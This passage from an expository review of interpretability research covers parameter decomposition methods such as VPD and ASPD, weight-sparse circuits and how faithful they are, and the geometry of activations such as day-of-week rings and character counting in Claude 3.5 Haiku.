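Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. Keeping 15 per cent of the 331 million weights still leaves about 50 million, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original. Performance fell sharply when the researchers kept only 1 per cent, which is close to the original number.

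A better measure than effectiveness would probably not help much. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens each. They found that 47.6 per cent helped on average and 12.7 per cent had no effect. Many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign, and about half of those would be positive by chance. Even counting only the clear cases, tens of per cent of all the weights helped, which means tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model.

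This standard is strict because it keeps every weight that helps, however little. In the sample, 2.43 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent provided 99 per cent. For the whole model, 2.43 per cent is about 8 million weights, which is still nearly three times the original number of parameters. These estimates treat each weight separately, and removing many at once could have other effects.

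Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary for reading circuits from weights but doesn't produce a sparse, readable model when the units are individual tokens and transcoder features. They suspect other units would work better. For example, suppose any of 100 word-ending tokens can come before any of 100 word-beginning tokens. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights, all of them helpful. Using one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" takes 200 weights to assign the tokens to units and one to connect the units.

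The transcoder had some polysemantic features, and the four heads were probably polysemantic too, so better units may well exist. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different share of interference. Splitting the original weight matrices into learned pieces would not avoid the problem by itself, because the connections between those pieces also pass through the residual stream.

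Some researchers instead encourage sparse connections during training. One method forces most of a transformer's weights to be zero, which makes its circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable. Another trains a cross-layer transcoder so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. But Turner and colleagues cite a replication of the first method by Drori, who found that its circuits could be small and interpretable without matching what the model computes.

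## Splitting the weights themselves into components

A transcoder's features belong to a second network, not to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the two networks compute different kinds of functions, so it is hard to relate an account of the transcoder to the model's weights and nonlinearities. A transcoder may represent functions that the original layer could not.

Someone who finds a transcoder feature for emoticons still doesn't know which of the model's weights to change to alter its emoticon predictions. A replacement that matches the model on its training text may also diverge from the model on other text because it works differently inside.

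Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces instead, and any selection of those pieces is still a set of weights for the original architecture.

### Requirements for the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c measures the input along v_c and writes the result along u_c, like a term of the singular value decomposition. But the directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum equal the original matrix exactly.

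Many different sums give the same matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues use their other requirements to choose among them. The pieces must be simple, only a few should be necessary on any given input, and the rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. They call a decomposition with this last property mechanistically faithful.

Removing all the unnecessary subcomponents at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so neither would count as necessary under the weaker test. Both count as necessary under the strict test, because removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5.

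Two methods from 2025 introduced most of these ideas. "Interpretability in Parameter Space" describes attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used components that were each as large as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the computation by using rank-one components, and tested them with random ablations. Both methods were applied mainly to toy models, though other researchers applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 Small. In language models, random ablations were too weak a test, because a deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal left the output worse than random guessing. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains against such combinations.

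### Training against the worst ablation

A separate network estimates the importance g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). This network is a transformer with about 400 million parameters in its layers, six times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, and it sees the whole text, including later tokens. Its estimates limit how far training can turn each subcomponent down. The subcomponent's mask, the number that multiplies it, is

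m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Training runs the model with masked weights and lowers a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks that a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
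| Importance minimality | Importance values above zero |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder penalty | The squared size of Δ |

The frequency term exists because a rank-one piece can still do two jobs. In some decompositions, a subcomponent served one purpose when the input pointed strongly along v_c and an unrelated one when it pointed the opposite way. Apart from a constant, a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens of a batch costs

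n · log₂(1 + n)

One subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the loss. Two that are each important on 500 tokens add about 8,970 together, so splitting one subcomponent's functions between two lowers the loss. The ordinary importance term would add 1,000 in both cases.

The search for the worst masks is also restricted to using the same values of r across many texts. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add 0.1 or −0.1 to a logit as noise. Together they typically shift it by about 1. A search that could choose r separately for each text might remove only the negative contributions and shift the logit by about 5, even though the model was not using any of these circuits. Sharing r directs the search toward flaws that recur across texts.

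### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They left the embeddings whole and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were alive at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token.

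| Subcomponents in use (without Δ) | Loss | Share of the model's training compute that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The loss of 2.94 is a better test of the sparse description. With about 205 subcomponents per token, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. That is close to the 10 per cent for OpenAI's single-layer SAE on GPT-4, but GPT-4 is so much larger that we can learn little from the comparison.

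In a more useful comparison on the same model, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less at a given sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained and tested the methods on matched objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. It still performed more evenly across objectives, while transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained for.

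VPD had no clear advantage in interpretability either. In an odd-one-out test like Paulo and Belrose's, with a language model making the choices, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### Unused capacity

Larger SAEs and transcoders tend to replace one broad unit with several narrow ones. The requirement about combinations should prevent this in VPD. For example, a decomposition might have ten subcomponents that each implement one whole mechanism, with each marked as necessary on a different tenth of the texts, plus a remainder that subtracts the nine surplus copies. These pieces add up to the right weights, and keeping only the necessary subcomponent gives the right output on every text. But switching on all ten and switching off the remainder gives ten times the right output, so the decomposition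 fails the requirement.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. In these runs and the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens, which is a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of working units grew nearly in proportion to the dictionary as it was enlarged from 4,000 to 32,000 units.

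The steady count suggests that the size of the decomposition depends on the model more than on the researcher's choice of capacity. It doesn't show that the pieces are the right ones, and a stronger search for bad masks gives reason for doubt. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are the same and grows as they differ:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
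|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. So a long enough search can find ways to remove only pieces that VPD labels unimportant and still make the model far worse than one that ignores the text. Because of the noise problem, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but they think much more is achievable. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough. The answer matters because they plan to understand a whole model by merging explanations of single texts into broader ones, which works only if the pieces omitted from one explanation do no harm when another includes them.

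### Attention across several heads

Attribution graphs based on transcoders usually take the attention pattern as given. VPD splits W_Q and W_K as well, so it can divide an attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. Leaving out the adjustment for position, the score is

score(i, j) = Σ_c,c′ (v_c · xᵢ) (u_c · u_c′) (v_c′ · xⱼ)

where c is a query subcomponent and c′ a key subcomponent.

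One head in the model's second layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, like the one in the induction circuit of Elhage and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, produce this behaviour in several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. This is good evidence that a whole head is the wrong unit for describing even an operation as basic as attending to the previous token.

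Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to most forms of "to be" and to verbs like "seem". It is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because otherwise it has no key subcomponent to match. A label based only on its activation would therefore be too broad.

### Editing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should change the model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

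They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank correction to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens, but not on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else, so they call the example cherry-picked. Still, they made the edit by reading the weights, without training on examples of the new behaviour. A transcoder feature doesn't directly allow such an edit.

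### Tying weight components to activation features

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published a method that learns features and weight components together. Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) pairs each component with one feature of an SAE-like encoder, which usually reads the residual stream. The component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise:

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c, where g_c is 1 or 0

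The components are trained to reproduce the matrix's output while the features are trained to reproduce the encoder's input activations. Unlike in VPD, the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers, because the target is the output of the matrix itself.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix in each of three models. They used the same kind of odd-one-out test, in which guessing would score 0.20.

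| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD was near chance on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance values as VPD's inventors had done. Cao and colleagues trained their own version of VPD on single matrices with a smaller importance network, so the result may understate what the method can do. ASPD also has an advantage on this test, because an SAE-like feature determines when each of its components counts as active.

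Two other tests used a separate SAE trained on the output of each matrix. The first compared the texts that activated an ASPD component with the texts that activated the output feature it affected most. In all three models, these were more similar than they would be for random pairs. In the second test, the researchers deleted the components with the largest effect on a chosen feature. With ASPD in Qwen3 8B, the resulting changes were 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when random components were deleted. The ratio was 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. In Gemma, the transcoder did best, with a ratio of 4.3 compared with 2.7 for ASPD.

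In exchange for these gains, ASPD doesn't require the components to add up to the original matrix, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried both requirements and left them out because the results were mixed or worse. Under their definition, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. Part of the objection to transcoders also applies to ASPD, because a network outside the model determines which components are on, and the components aren't guaranteed to add up to the model's weights.

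GPT-2 Small is the only whole model the method has covered so far. It split all 72 matrices into 442,368 components and recovered parts of the known circuit for indirect object identification. Deleting one query component and one key component from a head that responds to the repeated name largely suppressed that head's usual attention pattern. Some components were less specific than the circuit seems to require, such as one for "token after a name" rather than "token after John".

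### Training models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided the problem of splitting dense matrices by training new models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many nodes (such as neurons and residual stream channels) as they could while keeping the model's performance on that task. The remaining circuits often have nodes that match natural concepts, and few enough connections to draw on a whiteboard.

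A weight of exactly zero can't cause interference. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this the method's big advantage. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. When announcing the paper, Gao thought it unlikely that the team could ever pretrain a frontier model this way. The method also explains only the new model, not any model people already use.

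*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on two-layer models with 0.5 to 1.3 million non-zero parameters, trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full model was doing.

One check of pruning used a nonsensical task. The circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. So pruning can build a circuit for a task that the model never learned.

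Circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. In the full model, the head that chose between "he" and "she" attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over all the tokens but still got the right answer, because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. In another circuit, a node that was positive on male names in the full model became negative on female names after pruning.

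Drori also tested circuits on a kind of sentence not used for pruning. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The two names had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. The full model was right on 81 per cent of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, and many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and failed on the same-gender sentences.

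These results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori says they don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. The comparison with the original work is less direct because Drori set removed nodes to zero to get smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits but would have taken about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

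Bushnaq and colleagues ran into the same problem with their subcomponents. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895. The six formed two paths, one carrying femaleness forward from "princess" and the other responding to the verb, and they also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when a search was allowed to restore any of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six raised the probability of "her" but did not suppress the other predictions that the rest of the model was making.

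Pruning against such a search left 150 subcomponents. Even with these, the worst masks lowered the probability to 0.443, so some of the computation was still missing. The small circuit was easier to understand than the model and better at the task. This is a warning sign, because an accurate account of a model should also reproduce its uncertainty.

### Individual weights

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may serve many others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a short description could say when a single weight matters across all text. They set one MLP weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to pick out such passages. They then restored the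 weight only where a function was true and measured how much of the lost performance returned:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They repeated this with the weight restored only where the function was false. Suppose the loss is 2.3400 normally and 2.3410 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the function is true gives 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it where the function is false gives 2.3408, recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true on no more than half of all tokens.

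The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed, first on one new body of text and then reliably across ten:

| Model | One new body of text | Reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

One weight in the code model matters on the words "import" and "from". In another case, a neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine non-zero input weights, several of which each respond to numbers of a particular length, a detail missing from the neuron's label.

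The percentages depend heavily on the method. Changing the language model that wrote the functions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions can test only nearby tokens, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters whenever a passage refers to a person. The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single rate. Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights had no description that held up, and the descriptions that did hold up show only where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

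## Evidence from the shape of activation space

Labeling a single neuron, weight or learned feature does not show how it relates to the others. For example, the activation vectors for the seven days of the week could form a line, a ring or a set of unrelated points, and each arrangement would suit a different way of computing with days.

### What researchers measure

Most analyses start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If a few components account for nearly all the variance, the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the early residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku over tokens at each character position in a line of text, from 1 to 150. Six components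 accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. PCA doesn't show whether the model uses this variation, and averaging hides the scatter among individual tokens.

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within it. A circle's variance is split equally between two principal components, but a single angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to measure how the number of points within a small distance of a given point grows with that distance. Doubling the distance doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) concludes from PCA plots of Llama 3.1 8B activations that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface and vary by hue and lightness, which makes the intrinsic dimension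 2. Intrinsic dimension limits how many independent quantities the set can encode, but doesn't identify them.

To compare two vectors, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters so far in a line and for line width. In the residual stream, the cosine between the two sets of probe directions never exceeded about 0.25. After one attention head's W_Q and W_K transformed the directions, the best-matching pairs had a cosine close to 1. With a random head from the same layer, the cosines showed almost no pattern. Two representations can therefore look unrelated or nearly identical depending on which weights transform them.

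Researchers also fit smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, through the points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) did this for the days of the week by averaging the activations for each day and drawing a closed curve through the seven averages. The points between the averages come from the fitting method, so it takes further evidence to show that they play any role in the model's computation.

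### Days and months in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. For example, a location feature might split into independent parts for latitude and longitude, and a dog-breed feature into parts for individual breeds that never occur together.

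"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped the directions in an SAE's dictionary by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the results. In GPT-2 Small, three of the 1,000 groups represented the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

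A circle in a model's activations is weak evidence by itself that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 has circles for days of the week and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143, so Engels and colleagues used these two models for their interventions.

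They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to a unit circle, with day number α at

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

To change Monday into Thursday, the researchers moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the angle encoded the day. The plane therefore contains enough information for later layers to determine which day the prompt mentions.

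Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating half a turn. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both mean March.

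The addition happens in layer 18, but a circle for the answer's month can't be found reliably until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons left accuracy at 86 per cent. These neurons do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10. A plot of the months would not reveal these circles. The result covers only one model and questions that add forwards.

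Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if points between days on the ring represented times between those days. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that such phrases shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by more than an hour.

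Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days did not produce activations along the arc between them either. With "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the ring. When the researchers steered around the ring at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 produced the smooth changes that an earlier study had taken as a sign of continuity, probably because little computation remains after that layer. Days look more like seven separate states arranged in a ring than like points on a continuous circle. Day names are discrete, so the same may not be true of colours or temperatures.

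### Counting characters to the end of a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To continue it correctly, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, although it sees tokens, not character counts. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it.

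An attribution graph showed, in outline, that features for the current position and for the width of earlier lines activate features for the distance to the limit, which combine with features for the planned word to predict a line break. Ten learned features respond to the character count, each over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once. Together they closely reconstruct a twisting curve in the six-dimensional subspace, though the reconstruction has slight kinks near each feature's direction.

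Two interventions showed that Haiku uses this subspace. Setting it to zero in one early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions.

The curve also explains how attention compares the count with the width. In a simplified version with only two dimensions, count i sits on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees. If a head turns the counts by 16 degrees before comparing them, its score is

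cos(2i + 16 − 2k)

In Haiku, one attention head's score for a character count i and a line width k is highest when k = i + 8, so the head responds most when eight characters remain, whether the lines hold 50 characters or 100. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, because one head can't distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

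In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations classified real cases with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

The researchers also used their account to disrupt the model's prediction on the aluminium prompt. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in a code format where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects on the prediction.

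Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without looking at features. They made little progress because they didn't know that the model keeps line width and character count separate, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. Learned features revealed these quantities. But describing an attention head's work feature by feature requires a long list of interactions, which the geometry reduces to a single twist. They call the extra detail a "complexity tax". For the steps that involve the meaning of words, they had features but no geometric description.

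### Tiling a curve with separate directions

An SAE has no unit for a curve. It has to cover one with separate directions, each active over part of it, as the ten counting features do. The L1 penalty also rewards using many directions. Suppose an SAE must reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using evenly spaced directions that can only have positive strengths. The cheapest reconstruction uses the two directions nearest to the point, and with n directions the average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

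tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Directions on the circle | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The gain from adding SAE units shrinks quickly but never quite disappears. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of units covered it.

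They worried that common curves might use up units that an SAE needs for rare features. Suppose the nth unit on a common curve lowers the loss by about n^−(1+β), and a unit for the ith most common discrete feature lowers it by about i^−(1+α). Training should add units wherever they help most, until the two gains are equal:

i = n^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is smaller than α, the number of discrete features grows more slowly than the number of units on the curve, so most units in a very large dictionary end up on the curve. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features because nearly all the other units ended up on a single curve.

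Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. Reassuringly, when the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the shape and extra units soon stopped helping. The circles of Engels and colleagues also vary this way, because the largest principal component of those groups is usually a direction of intensity, which makes the whole shape more like a cone.

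Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent curved shapes and distinguished three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of units spans the whole shape. In shattering, different units cover different parts of it. In dilution, many overlapping units are active, and no small group accounts for the shape. The researchers first built data in which the shapes were known, placing 48 of them, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions and adding four together at a time. TopK SAEs with 512 units came closest to compact capture when about four units could be active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer units could be active and were diluted when many more could.

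The researchers then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 units, and examined how they represented quantities such as temperature, age and colour. For each quantity, they picked units one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most variance. The variance explained levelled off only after they had picked many more units than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. For years, most of the SAEs had some units that responded to the last digit, and so fired once a decade, and others that identified the decade.

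They argue that tiling explains two common complaints about SAEs. One is that repeated training gives different dictionaries. Eight directions can tile a circle from any starting angle, so two SAEs might differ by 22.5 degrees and have the same loss. The other is that steering with one feature is often ineffective or brittle. Adding the direction at 45 degrees at full strength to a point at 0 degrees on the unit circle moves the point only halfway to the intended angle and leaves it 1.85 from the centre, well off the circle.

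The evidence for the first argument is indirect. Directions from different SAEs matched poorly overall, but their activations matched well on inputs from a single manifold. That comparison mixed SAE designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Bhalla and colleagues showed that steering between averages along a manifold changed the output smoothly, but their main experiments did not compare this with steering single features. Tiling also cannot explain why a feature for something discrete, such as a script, would be unstable.

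### Neighbouring features

If several learned features cover one curve, someone who reads their labels separately will miss the curve. The obvious way to find such groups is to look for features that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did.

Templeton and colleagues used cosine similarity to explore the neighbourhoods of a few features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features nearest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature are for San Francisco landmarks such as Alcatraz. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Around a feature for immunology, there are separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, and a distant cluster for legal immunity. The distance between directions thus roughly follows relatedness in meaning.

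Larger dictionaries add features to these neighbourhoods. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million-unit dictionary becomes two in the 4-million-unit dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-unit dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had described such feature splitting in the one-layer model, where one base64 feature in a small dictionary became three in a larger one. They speculated that some clusters might be pieces of a manifold. But a cluster could also be a set of distinct, related concepts, and cosine similarity isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

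It also doesn't show whether two features ever interact. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply the overlap of two unit-length directions by the average product of their activations:

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) · E[fᵢ fⱼ]

Two features with a cosine of 0.9 score 0 if they are never active together. A pair with a cosine of 0.2 scores 0.02 if both are active on 1 per cent of tokens and the product of their activations averages 10 on those tokens.

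Bhalla and colleagues likewise had more success grouping features by their activity than by their direction. They took three features each for colours, days and temperature and tried five ways of sorting the nine into their groups. Cosine similarity failed. They got clear groups from how often one feature was active given that another was, and also from a statistical model of which features excite or exclude each other. This was a small test, but when they applied the statistical model to a whole dictionary, it again recovered groups for temperature and colour, along with one for political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

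### Dictionaries of subspaces

Sorting units into groups after training depends on how neatly the SAE has tiled the shape. Several 2026 methods build the groups in from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers for vision models, in which each entry in the dictionary is a small block of directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the assumption behind them as

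x = Σ_g z_g D_g + noise

where only a few blocks g are present, D_g holds the directions of one block and z_g holds its coordinates. The version it studies keeps the k blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length. A whole circle of colours can then switch on as one unit. The length of z_g gives the strength of the feature and its position gives the value, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) puts it for quantities such as how far a robot's gripper is open. In that paper's illustration, one block with three coordinates reconstructs a helix.

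Each block needs a size, so *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty on each block's singular values that lets its effective rank adapt to the feature. It also proves, under its assumptions, that a single sufficiently wide block can hold a whole feature. But training may still put two unrelated features in one block if they often occur together, for the same reason that an ordinary SAE may learn a unit for "red triangle". *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) accordingly describes blocks as making richer structure possible in the architecture, which doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A block also identifies only the subspace, so researchers still have to find the curve inside it.

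### Whether directions are enough

Engels and colleagues call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. A circle, for example, lies in a plane spanned by two directions. But the two directions have no clear meaning separately. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a ring of seven days, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate doesn't distinguish them.

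Seven directions, one per day, would avoid this problem, and Gupta and colleagues' findings make this description more attractive than it looked in 2024. If the arcs between the days are empty, seven features miss little except the order of the days. Character counts are harder to describe this way. Ten features can describe Haiku's count up to reconstruction error, but they give a much longer account of what the attention heads do. A linear probe can also make a representation look simpler than it is. One predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie along a curve in six dimensions.

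Geometric evidence has the opposite weakness, because a shape can be easy to see but be weak evidence about the computation. Researchers usually choose prompts that differ only in the quantity they are studying, so that quantity is bound to dominate the principal components. A smooth closed curve can also be drawn through any seven points. The order of the days is better evidence. Seven points can be joined in a loop in 360 ways, and for every ring that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the shortest loop put the days in calendar order. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the order may come from correlations between words in the training text, which can produce circular arrangements whether or not the model uses those arrangements to calculate.

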